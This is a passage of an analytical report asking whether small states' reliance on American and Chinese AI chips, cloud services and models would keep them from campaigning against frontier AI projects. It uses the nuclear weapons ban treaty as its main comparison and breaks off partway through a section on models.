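# Would dependence on American and Chinese AI stop small states from campaigning against frontier AI projects?

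## What is the argument that dependence would keep small states quiet?

A frontier AI project is an effort to build the most capable general AI systems. Companies in the United States and China have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Some of these companies say they want to build superintelligence, AI that would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Most other governments cannot build such systems or order anyone to stop building them. But they could try to make the projects disreputable, as many states without nuclear weapons have tried to do with the bomb.

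But the same governments get their AI chips, cloud services and models largely from those two countries, and many of them hope that AI will make them richer. A small state that denounced a frontier project would be denouncing its own supplier. This raises the suspicion that no such campaign will ever start. The suspicion is plausible, but it rests on several separate claims about what states gain, what they fear and what they have done before, each of which could be wrong.

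### How weak states might shame strong ones

Stigmatization is a deliberate effort to mark a weapon, project or practice, and those who keep it, as unacceptable. The sociologist Erving Goffman defined a stigma in 1963 as "an attribute that is deeply discrediting". *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Sauer and Reveraert, 2018) applied the concept to states that own nuclear weapons. It uses a scheme from two later sociologists, Bruce Link and Jo Phelan, in which people label a difference, attach a bad stereotype to the label, divide "us" from "them", and finally treat "them" as worth less. A person is discredited when he differs from what the people around him expect. Campaigners can therefore change an owner's standing by changing what others expect of him, even if the weapon or project itself stays the same.

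Sauer and Reveraert insist that stigma must target nuclear-armed states, rather than the weapons themselves as most writers on the subject suggest, because its purpose is to change what those states do. The same reasoning makes an AI campaign awkward for small countries. Condemning "dangerous AI" in general would offend nobody and probably change nothing, while naming the companies and governments behind the projects would mean criticizing their own AI suppliers.

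The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) is the main attempt to shame the nuclear powers through law. States adopted it at the United Nations in July 2017 by 122 votes to one, and it came into force in January 2021. It forbids its members to make, own, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Its supporters hoped a legal ban would make possession harder to defend in public, and so start arguments inside nuclear-armed democracies and umbrella states, which are non-nuclear states that an ally has promised to defend with its nuclear weapons. They did not expect the treaty to disarm anyone by itself.

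It is unclear whether weak states can stigmatize strong ones. Link and Phelan hold that stigma needs power, and in their historical examples the powerful stigmatize the weak. Sauer and Reveraert respond with the philosopher Hannah Arendt's distinction between strength, which a single person or thing can have, and power, which a group has only when its members act together. States without nuclear weapons had always outnumbered those with them, but on this account they began to use their numbers only around 2010, when diplomats and campaign groups shifted the discussion from deterrence to what a nuclear explosion does to people. If numbers are the only power small states have, dependence would take it away by keeping each of them from speaking, and nobody would have to answer the campaign's arguments.

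Speaking up does not guarantee success either. The nuclear-armed states still regard their arsenals as a source of prestige, and Sauer and Reveraert describe several ways the target of a stigma can resist it. It can avoid meetings where the subject comes up, deny that the label fits, claim that the weapon serves a higher purpose, or blame a dangerous neighbour, as India does when it points to China and Pakistan. Frontier developers can already use the last two responses by pointing to the medical breakthroughs they promise and to their rival across the Pacific.

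A taboo is a prohibition so widely accepted that hardly anyone considers breaking it. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, whom Sauer and Reveraert cite, argues that a taboo on using nuclear weapons developed even during the Cold War, but that it never covered owning them. A campaign against frontier AI projects would condemn building something, which is closer to owning a weapon than to using one. The taboo on use is therefore the less relevant nuclear precedent, although it is the better-known success.

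### Small states, supplier states and the layers of AI supply

The usual rule of thumb at the United Nations is that a small state has fewer than about 10 million people. It comes from the Forum of Small States, an informal group that Singapore helped to found in 1992. Members that outgrow the limit do not have to leave (Shanmugam, 2012, *Introductory Remarks by Minister for Foreign Affairs and Minister for Law*). Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Small States*, puts the membership at 108, more than half of the UN's 193 states. That majority is mostly nominal because the forum takes no common negotiating positions.

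Most of what analysts have written about AI dependence concerns middle powers, larger countries such as Japan that also cannot build frontier AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that Europe, Japan and South Korea sell lithography systems, memory chips and other goods that American technology companies rely on. A small state such as Fiji, which sells no such goods, has less to threaten in return, though it may also attract less attention.

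The supplier states are the United States and China, whose governments have legal power over the leading AI companies. These companies are the providers, which sell chips, cloud computing or AI models. Their interests differ from their governments' because a provider loses revenue whenever its government cuts off a customer.

The providers sell AI in layers. The bottom layer is chips, specialised processors that supply compute, the processing power for training and running AI models. The next is the cloud, data centres full of these chips that customers rent over the internet. The top layer is the models, which most people reach through the developer's own service. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone can download their trained parameters and run them without the developer's permission. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, count more layers,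 including minerals, energy, data and talent, and conclude that almost no country can control all of them.

A supplier can cut off these layers at different speeds. Chips already installed keep working, but access to a model on the developer's servers can end the same day. A country also may not control the data centres on its own soil. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment value, which may bring them within reach of American law. Many countries have no such centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count that found large clusters with AI chips in only 33 countries. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) observes that, under Washington's offers to help partners build "sovereign AI", even a government that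 sets its own rules for how people use AI would still depend on chips, models and cloud services under American control.

### What a campaign could consist of

Private groups have already begun campaigning against frontier AI projects. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it (quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued for a ban under international law.

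A government that joined the campaign could choose how much to commit to it. A speech at the General Assembly takes a morning of a diplomat's time, and a vote for a critical resolution makes the state's position public. A treaty among states that don't build frontier AI, modelled on the TPNW, would prohibit most of its members from doing things they already cannot do, so its force would come from condemning others' projects. Refusing to host a frontier developer's data centres or buy its products would be expensive.

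Some proposals go much further. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* sets out a treaty whose members would restrict imports of AI services from outsiders and control their own exports of AI-related hardware and software. If outsiders continued dangerous research, penalties would escalate from targeted sanctions to full economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence. Members would impose penalties in unison so that any retaliation falls on all of them, and nothing would take effect until the signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its people. Small states could not reach the population threshold alone, since even 108 countries with 10 million people each would have only about 13% of the world's population.

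Dependence could also support restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts with a halt led by the United States and China, and assumes that the two could bring in nearly every other country, using economic sanctions where necessary. Under that plan, small states' reliance on their suppliers would pull them into the ban. The worry that dependence would keep small states quiet therefore applies only to campaigns that the supplier states oppose.

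### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. States that supported the nuclear ban gave up little by doing so.
2. Small states gain much from American and Chinese AI, or expect to.
3. The supplier states can withdraw it.
4. They would withdraw it to punish critics, or small states fear that they would.
5. That fear outweighs what a small state expects from a campaign.

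If all five claims hold, small states will stay quiet about frontier AI, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) is no reason to think otherwise. Unlike the other four, the claim about the treaty is meant to rule out a precedent. Without it, the treaty would be an example of small states defying great powers despite some harm to their own interests.

The premise has good initial support. De Champchesnel (2021) notes in *The TPNW enters into force* that every member of the nuclear ban treaty had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the older Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?* provides a sharper test by comparing 197 states. It found that pressure from regional neighbours made a state more likely to commit, but only if the state had earlier non-proliferation commitments and did not see the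 ban as weakening its security. The study counted 44 states with such a security reason to stay out, because they own nuclear weapons or are protected by an ally's, and 153 without one. The dependence argument is that, with AI, nearly all of the 153 would have a similar reason to stay out. A state that kept supporting the ban despite losing aid, trade or military help would be evidence against the premise.

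Small states' own statements show that they want AI. In IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which Singapore's digital regulator compiled with Rwanda, Fiji's ambassador in Geneva calls AI development "crucial for small states like Fiji", and Timor-Leste's technology agency sees a chance to overcome old obstacles to development. These statements express hopes, but a government can fear losing benefits it hopes for as well as income it already has. Stronger evidence of dependence would be public services that already run on foreign models and that nobody could replace within a year. If most of the useful work turned out to run on downloaded models and modest local machines, the premise that small states depend on American and Chinese AI would be much weaker.

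Whether the supplier states can withdraw access depends mostly on law and engineering. The US government showed that it can in June 2026, when an export-control order led the American developer Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that Beijing could restrict its companies' future models too. A small state is less vulnerable to withdrawal if it has a fallback, such as an open-weight model already on local machines, a second supplier or a stock of chips.

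The fourth premise uses "or" to join two different claims about punishing critics. One is that a supplier state would actually punish them. Strong evidence for this would be a documented case in which a government criticised a project and then lost a licence or a contract, and officials gave the criticism as their reason. Cases in which critics kept their licences and contracts would be evidence against it. The June 2026 order is weak evidence either way, because it affected friends and critics alike.

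The other claim is only that small states expect punishment, which could be true even if no supplier intended any. Brookings lists what Washington could threaten if middle powers organised on their own, including licence conditions on advanced chips and tighter terms in cloud contracts. It also describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026. The letter warned governments that they could not combine Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, with "duplicative initiatives" at odds with it. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, which concerned rival memberships, not criticism. Still, an official in a small foreign ministry who reads about it might put off a speech criticising American AI companies.

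A small state with both American and Chinese suppliers should have less to fear from a quarrel with one of the two countries, but a campaign against frontier AI projects in general would offend both. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, describes how Singapore avoids leaning on one side by hosting both American and Chinese technology companies.

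The fifth premise, that a small state would expect to lose more than it gains by campaigning, is the hardest to test. The expected gain is roughly the difference its voice makes to the campaign's chances, multiplied by what success would be worth to it, plus any credit it earns at home or among its neighbours. The expected loss is the chance of punishment multiplied by the damage. One small state's voice makes a tiny difference, and the benefits of success would go to everyone while the punishment would fall on the speaker. Two things could still make campaigning worthwhile. A government that believes superintelligence might end in human extinction will value even a slight change in the odds. The chance of punishment should also fall as more states speak, since a supplier can punish one customer far more easily than eighty. The premise could therefore be true of the first state to speak but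 false of the fortieth. If dependent states criticised the projects in regional clusters, that would suggest such an effect. Evidence that ministers had dropped a statement to protect a data centre deal would support the premise.

### Punishment, fear and enthusiasm

Small states might say little about frontier projects for several reasons. One is open punishment, where a supplier state acts against a critic and other states take note. Another is anticipatory silence, where a government keeps quiet for fear of punishment that nobody has threatened. A third is sincere enthusiasm, where a government likes AI and sees nothing to condemn. From outside, this looks the same as silence caused by fear. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it.

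A government that is quiet out of fear, rather than enthusiasm for AI, would start to speak out if its supply were safe whatever it said. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can compare what officials say in public and in private, or what a government said before and after the scare of June 2026. Comparing more dependent states with less dependent ones is easier but can mislead, because the countries keenest on AI are likely to buy the most of it. Dependence and quiet would then go together even if nobody were afraid. Some governments may also be quiet because they have few officials who follow the subject; the small states' playbook lists a shortage of expertise among their problems.

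A single statement can fit more than one of these explanations. According to ORF Middle East, the Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How told parliament in May 2026 that the government had no direct access to Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, and that Singapore should not count on early access to every frontier model. He described the dependence frankly and criticised nobody. A government might choose those words because it was afraid of its supplier, or only because it wanted the next model sooner.

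## What did states without nuclear weapons give up by banning them?

Most supporters of the nuclear ban gave up almost nothing in law. They had promised decades earlier not to acquire nuclear weapons, and many belonged to regions whose governments already kept the weapons off their soil. The claim that joining required little sacrifice is therefore largely right, but it helps the dependence argument less than it seems to, because supporters worked to keep the sacrifice small while they were negotiating the treaty. The states that would have had to give up something significant mostly stayed out, so the membership list is a poor guide to how governments behave when a campaign requires sacrifice. The few supporters that had something to lose are better evidence.

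### What the treaty added to older promises

A member of the treaty may not develop, make, test, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons. It may not transfer or receive them, use or threaten to use them, or let another state station them on its territory. It also may not help, encourage or induce anyone else to do any of this.

States without nuclear weapons had already given up most of what the ban prohibits. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, they promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, accept control of anyone else's, or seek help in making them. A state that has no bomb and may not get one cannot test, stockpile or use one either, so banning those acts as well did not restrict it further. Some governments intended this. Futter and Samuel (2023), in *Accommodating Nutopia*, quote South Africa's ambassador telling the negotiating conference in 2017 that the ban "should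 not impose new obligations" beyond those of the older treaty.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does allow states without nuclear weapons to host another country's. American nuclear bombs can sit at air bases in Germany and Italy because the United States keeps control of them. Regional treaties on nuclear-weapon-free zones forbid such hosting by their members in Latin America and the Caribbean, Africa, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia and Central Asia. Mathy's *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?* (2023), the comparison of 197 states that found an effect of regional pressure, counts 105 states that have ratified a zone treaty. Tonga is a typical case. It had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1971 and to the South Pacific zone since 1996 when it joined the ban on 7 July 2026, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Tonga*.

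The ban on assisting and encouraging goes further than the older promises. It has little practical effect on Tonga, which nobody is asking for help with warheads, but it matters to a state that lends a nuclear power a port, an airfield or a missile range. Members also have to urge other states to join, which could be awkward for a government on friendly terms with a nuclear power. A ban on the transit of nuclear weapons would have hurt more, because it would have affected American submarine patrols. Some states wanted one, but the final text does not mention transit.

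### The vote and the members

In 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The Netherlands was the only NATO country at the talks, and its government attended because parliament had made it do so. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their other allies had boycotted the negotiations.

Nine years later, the treaty has 75 full members and another 26 states that have signed but not ratified it, according to the UN report in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together, these make up 101 of the world's 197 states. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) finds that all 54 African states support the treaty in some form, while 33 of Europe's 47 states oppose it. Of the 33 umbrella states it counts, 29 are in Europe.

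Voting for the ban was also easier than joining it. By Mathy's count, 40 of the states that voted yes had neither signed nor ratified the treaty by February 2023.

The members held their first Review Conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. In a declaration adopted by consensus, they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on every other state to join, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) adds that they took nine decisions and agreed on an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund. None of this required the members to give up much. The nuclear powers and the states under the American umbrella had stayed away, as Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries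 Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) noted, so hardly any of the states taking part relied on the deterrence they condemned. The members did not settle who would pay for long-term help to victims.

### What separated the joiners from the rest

Mathy scored each state's commitment to the ban between 0 and 1. The 68 states that had ratified by February 2023 scored 1, the 27 that had only signed scored 0.67, the 40 that had only voted yes scored 0.33, and the remaining 62 scored 0. To measure regional pressure, he sorted nearly all states into 14 groups, such as the Caribbean Community, and calculated the share of a state's fellow members that had signed or acceded before the treaty came into force. For Jamaica, this was nine of twelve, or 75%, well above his cut-off of 57%. He also recorded whether a state had accepted a nuclear-weapon-free zone and whether it had a local partner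 of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition that promoted the treaty.

The last factor was whether joining would seem to weaken a state's security. Mathy's rule was that it would for the 44 states that had nuclear weapons or were under an ally's nuclear umbrella, and not for the other 153.

He then used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of conditions that reliably go together with an outcome. He found one for commitment, which was strong regional pressure, membership of a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and no nuclear weapons or umbrella to lose. Of the 83 states that fitted this description, 70 had signed or ratified. The combination had a consistency of 0.85 out of 1, so states that fitted it usually did commit, and a coverage of 0.60, so it accounted for somewhat more than half of all commitment. Having a local ICAN partner made no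 difference. Mathy also used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the probability of an outcome, to study ratification alone. Regional pressure and zone membership made ratification more likely, and a perceived security loss made it less likely.

Of the 44 states with something to lose, only Kazakhstan, which has a Russian guarantee and suffered decades of Soviet nuclear tests, had joined the ban. Kyrgyzstan, another Russian ally, has since announced that it would join, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025). No state under the American nuclear umbrella has joined.

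This is good evidence that states under a nuclear umbrella stay out of the ban. It is much weaker evidence that the other 153 gave up nothing, because the coding assumes this. Mathy did not examine what each of them stood to lose in trade, aid or goodwill, and he concedes that the coding also misses some of what they stood to lose in security. Singapore is one of the 153, but it has let the US Navy use its bases under a 2005 agreement. During the negotiations it asked for wording that would leave transit to each state's discretion, and it abstained after failing to get it. Argentina voted yes but never signed. Beatrice Fihn, who then led ICAN, blamed American pressure, but as a campaigner she had an interest in that explanation, and Mathy leaves the case open.

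On his figures, 59 of the 153 had neither signed nor ratified by 2023, so having little to give up was evidently not enough to make a state join. Some of the 59 may have had something less obvious to lose, as Singapore did. Others perhaps had little interest in the subject, or few officials to spare for it.

The measure of regional pressure is also weak, since it counts neighbours' signatures, and neighbours with a shared history may sign together without any pressure. Still, some of the holdouts did join later. Tonga was one of the 13 states that fitted Mathy's combination and had not yet signed.

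If AI gave nearly every state something to lose, his result would suggest that peer pressure to condemn frontier projects would fail almost everywhere. But the 44 states in his data feared losing protection from attack. A government might not guard its access to cloud computing as closely as its defence, and we can't tell from his data whether it would.

A later study, *Regional socialization and disarmament preferences* (2024), analysed 130 statements from the treaty's meetings in 2022 and 2023. It used Wordfish, a program that places speakers along a line according to which words they use more or less often than other speakers. The speakers ranged from those who treat disarmament as a matter of security and verification to those who treat it as a humanitarian cause. Members of the Latin American zone, and to a lesser extent the African one, leaned towards the humanitarian end. Closeness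 to the United States, measured by votes in the UN General Assembly, had no significant effect.

That last result is only weak evidence against the dependence argument. The test used only the 2022 meeting and at most fifty states, so it could easily miss a modest effect. It also covered only governments that chose to attend and speak, so it left out any state that stayed away for fear of American displeasure.

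### Keeping nuclear energy out of it

Many developing states wanted nuclear weapons banned but also wanted to build reactors. Futter and Samuel call this outlook "Nutopia", a term from the scholar Columba Peoples. They trace it to the months after Hiroshima, when American, British and Soviet ministers discussed a UN commission to abolish atomic weapons and promote atomic energy. In 1953 President Eisenhower promised to spread civilian nuclear technology under the name Atoms for Peace. Two years later the Asian and African governments that met at Bandung welcomed the idea, and the Non-Aligned Movement that grew out of that meeting has defended access to the technology ever since. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. But as exporters tightened their controls, non-aligned governments began to complain that rules against proliferation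 were keeping them poor.

They raised this complaint in the ban negotiations. Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Cuba and the Philippines each asked for language protecting peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The first draft had no such clause, but the final preamble included one. Several anti-nuclear groups objected to it, but no state did. Futter and Samuel argue that without the clause, many developing states would have stayed out and the treaty would have had difficulty getting the fifty ratifications it needed.

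The quoted speeches clearly show that delegations cared about nuclear energy, but they don't quite show that delegations would have abandoned the treaty without the clause. The clause may also have had little legal effect, since, as Futter and Samuel point out, nothing else in the treaty restricts reactors. It may have served mainly to reassure governments about later amendments.

The quarrel over inspections is better evidence because it concerned a real obligation. Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands wanted the treaty to require the Additional Protocol, a stricter inspection agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency access to undeclared sites as well as declared ones. Several states refused. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and others had long rejected the protocol on principle, saying they would take on no more duties until the nuclear powers met theirs. The final text only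 requires members to keep the safeguards they already have.

So supporters gave up little, partly because most states had never wanted nuclear weapons and partly because governments with a material interest at stake bargained to limit what they gave up. Governments could presumably bargain for an equivalent clause on useful AI. But such a clause would only protect members from their own treaty. A supplier that had not joined could still take offence and sell its technology to someone else.

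A similar worry may have affected the members' first meeting, held in Vienna in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. Ireland and others wanted to name Russia, but the majority did not, and the final declaration condemned "any and all nuclear threats" without naming a country. Futter and Samuel attribute this to economic ties, particularly many developing countries' links with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. The text analysis of the two meetings is consistent with their explanation. Germany and Norway, which are not members, made 33 of the 70 mentions of Russia. Only two African countries mentioned it, one of them only in a list of nuclear-armed states.

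Another possible explanation comes from Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog, whom Futter and Samuel quote. They report that many delegations saw the Russian threats as one more case of bad behaviour by nuclear powers and saw no reason to single out Russia. Both motives could have been at work, and comparing states with and without Russian reactor deals would help show how much each mattered. If Futter and Samuel are right, governments that depended on Russia still condemned nuclear threats in Vienna but avoided naming Russia because of that dependence. An AI campaign could easily go the same way, with many speeches against dangerous AI and very few against any company or government that builds it.

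### The American letter of 2020

In October 2020, when 47 states had ratified the treaty and only three more were needed for it to take effect, the United States wrote to governments that had joined and asked them to withdraw. It acknowledged their sovereign right to ratify but said they had made "a strategic error", according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons*. It also claimed that the five original nuclear powers and NATO stood united against the treaty's possible effects. An unofficial paper sent with the letter called the ban "dangerously counterproductive" (Kimball 2020, *Ban Treaty Set to Enter Into Force*).

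There is no sign that any of them withdrew. Honduras deposited the fiftieth ratification on 24 October, a few days after the letter became public, and the number of members has kept rising since. Honduras is a poor country whose largest trading partner is the United States, so it had something at stake when it ratified.

Still, the letter was a mild test. In the passages that journalists published, Washington gave reasons and made a request but attached no penalty to refusing. It also wrote to many governments at once, most of which had already ratified and would have had to back down in public. A quiet warning to a single undecided government would be a harder test. Opposition to the treaty was also less united than Washington claimed. On the day of the fiftieth ratification, China announced that its own aims were "fundamentally in line" with the treaty's purposes, although it has not joined.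 A small state that depended on Beijing therefore had little reason to fear its anger over the ban, but it could hardly expect the same tolerance if it condemned Chinese AI companies.

### Sweden and Switzerland

Futter and Samuel name five early champions of a ban: Norway, Austria, Ireland, Switzerland and Sweden. Only Austria and Ireland have joined the treaty. Norway, a NATO member, did not take part in the negotiations. Switzerland helped negotiate the treaty but then, according to the 2024 text analysis, decided to put cooperation with NATO countries ahead of joining.

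Sweden voted for the ban treaty in 2017 but never signed it. Swedish newspapers reported that summer that the US defence secretary, James Mattis, had warned his Swedish counterpart that signing would damage defence cooperation between the two countries. In 2019 a government-commissioned inquiry advised against joining the treaty, and the government announced that it would not sign for the time being. Sweden has since joined NATO.

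Sweden's case is about as close as the nuclear record comes to what the dependence argument predicts for AI, in which a government supports a ban, receives a private warning from the country it relies on, and drops out. But the warning may not have been the only reason Sweden dropped out. It had also lost the argument over stricter inspections, and Swedish critics of the treaty thought the text was badly drafted. Sweden stood to lose military help against Russia, which few governments would give up. It still attended the members' meeting in 2022 as an observer and spoke there.

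Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat and a leading force behind the treaty, thinks umbrella states generally hold back in part for reasons that have little to do with nuclear weapons. In *How Nuclear Dependent States Could Respond to the Entry into Force* (2021), he mentions the future of the transatlantic alliance and of American security guarantees. If he is right, a state may keep quiet on one subject to protect a relationship that covers many others, and its access to AI would be only one of the things it was protecting.

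### Three island states under American protection

The Marshall Islands, Palau and Micronesia come closest to a natural experiment. All three are tiny Pacific countries with compacts of free association, under which the United States defends them, pays them substantial sums and gets military access in return. None belonged to the South Pacific nuclear-free zone when the ban opened for signature, and each made a different choice about it.

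The Marshall Islands had strong reasons to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices there between 1946 and 1958, and the contamination remains. In 2014 the country sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice, including the United States, which is responsible for its defense. It voted for the treaty in 2017, and ICAN's *Marshall Islands* records that the cabinet approved joining that October and sent a resolution to parliament. Parliament never adopted it. Since 2018 the country has abstained on the yearly UN resolution that welcomes the treaty.

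The draft resolution noted that joining "may have legal implications" for the compact. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Marshall Islands* finds the country's conduct compatible with every prohibition except the one on assisting, encouraging or inducing, which it breaches by letting the US military test nuclear-capable missiles at Kwajalein Atoll. But in *Submission to the Nitijela's Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs and Trade*, lawyers at Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic told the parliament that one could read the treaty and the compact as compatible, even though the compact gives Washington full authority over defence.

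Marshallese officials still had reason to be wary. In 2009, when their country was considering the treaty against landmines, an American diplomatic cable warned that ratifying it would be "problematic" if the United States ever needed to store mines there. The cable, quoted in Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Marshall Islands*, added that ratification would affect Marshallese citizens' ability to serve in the US armed forces. No comparable threat over the nuclear ban has come to light, so the country's hesitation may have been anticipatory silence, prompted by the earlier warning about landmines.

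The president, Hilda Heine, has explained it differently. In 2024 she said that the treaty did too little about the effects of nuclear weapons. RNZ's *Marshall Islands signs treaty banning nuclear weapons in the South Pacific* reports that a year later, as she signed the South Pacific zone treaty, she attributed her country's absence from the ban and other nuclear treaties largely to "our unique historical and geopolitical circumstances". The second explanation sounds more like a reference to the compact. The government balked at this treaty even though it had been willing to take the United States to court. One possible reason is that the lawsuit, whatever offence it gave, did not require the country to stop anything the US military was doing on its territory.

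Micronesia has no missile range, and the Monitor judges that it could join the treaty without changing its conduct, but it is the only state in Oceania that opposes the treaty. The treaty's legal obligations cannot explain this opposition. Loyalty to Washington might, though the Monitor gives no reason for Micronesia's position.

Palau signed the treaty on the first day and in May 2018 became the first Pacific state to ratify it. Its compact with the United States lets American ships and aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons use its territory, which seems to conflict with the ban. Island Times' *Another 1st for Palau* reports that then-president Tommy Remengesau saw no conflict, because the United States does not have to confirm whether any ship or plane is carrying nuclear weapons. He was in effect choosing not to ask, and he could also present the treaty as an old national position because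 Palau's constitution had restricted nuclear weapons for more than thirty years. The United States does not appear to have punished Palau for ratifying, since Congress approved twenty years of new funding for all three compact states in 2024.

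## What do small states get from American and Chinese AI providers?

Palau's compact showed its government roughly what it could lose by offending Washington, but no such document exists for AI. Small states get AI through chip orders, cloud contracts, school projects and private subscriptions, many of which don't involve their governments. Most of the supply is American, though Chinese supply is important in some countries, such as Laos. The AI projects that small governments run themselves are mostly pilots, and losing them now would do limited harm. Suddenly losing cloud services would be much worse. Beyond that, governments mainly risk losing the growth and security they expect AI to bring later.

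### Chips

The Sovereign AI Index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) listed 185 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China by June 2026. To qualify, a project must have substantial public funding, be explicitly linked to the national interest, and build up domestic compute, models or data. Governments hope these projects will make them less dependent on foreign providers, but the American company Nvidia still supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The true share may be higher because some entries do not name a chip. CNAS also estimates that 90% of the compute for frontier AI is in the United States and China.

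*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that an American company had designed the chips in every AI project whose chips it could identify.

If chip sales stopped, a country's existing chips would keep working at first. The country would notice the loss when it wanted to expand, or years later, when its chips had fallen so far behind newer ones that they were no longer worth running. The cost of replacing them depends on what the country wants to do with them. Woodward and Rogoyski put a cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual size for frontier work, at three to five billion dollars, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, a thousand chips for a government's own use would cost $30 million to $50 million.

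In an embargo, though, the main difficulty would be political rather than financial, because the obvious alternative seller is China. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026. A day later Malaysia distanced itself from the statement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Downplays Huawei Deal as US Checks China's AI Reach* (2025). Malaysia is much larger than Fiji or Estonia, so if it found the Chinese option too awkward to announce, they would probably find it even harder.

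### Data centres and cloud services

For the review of 775 projects, the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about national computing projects for each of 193 countries. They checked the sources by hand and recorded who ran each site. They found projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. Few owners publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

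| Nationality of operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five sites, but those sites account for nearly half of the investment, so they are evidently larger than average. Among sites with an identified operator, the American share of investment is about 75%. The Chinese share includes sites inside China and drops to 1% without them. That 1% is probably too low, since public information on Chinese projects is scarce. The search also ended in the third quarter of 2024, before many of the projects in the CNAS index began.

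The same study roughly estimates that American law might reach about 76% of the world's compute. The calculation starts with an industry estimate that 54% of capacity is on American soil, then adds 48% of the remaining 46%. The result is affected by every gap in the table. It also includes compute abroad where Washington could claim authority over the operator, but a host government might resist such a claim. China's reach looks much narrower. Chinese companies were the only identified operators, by investment, in eight countries, compared with 26 for American companies. The Chinese sites are concentrated in countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh, none of which is small.

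Losing cloud services would hurt a wider range of people than losing either of the other two layers, because the same data centres also hold ordinary records and run websites and payment systems. An operator could lock a customer out within a day, but moving to another host would probably take a government months, even with good backups, and longer without them. Europe's experience suggests that no small state could build a full replacement. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) judged that European dependence on American cloud companies "seems set to stay" despite Gaia-X, a European programme to build alternatives.

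A state could make a more modest replacement by running capable models on its own machines for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars to set up. It would protect ministries and power grids, but most businesses would still depend on American or Chinese providers.

A data centre at home does not end the dependence either. More than three-fifths of the projects in the CNAS index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026, which may show some real movement away from foreign companies, though these projects may still run on Nvidia chips. Providers also sell independence as a product. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey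 and colleagues (2026) compare "sovereign" clouds and AI factories with the oil concessions of the last century, which gave foreign companies control of production on another country's territory. They admit that the comparison is loose, because oil companies extracted something the host already had.

### Models

Few governments try to build a competitive model. Most fine-tune an open-weight model made abroad, which means training it further on local data. Of the 25 model projects in the index that disclose their starting point, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025, but CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds them in six countries. One is Singapore, where a state-backed programme has fine-tuned models from Alibaba, Google and Meta to work better in Southeast Asian languages, according to The Wire China's *Surrounding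 American AI from the South*.

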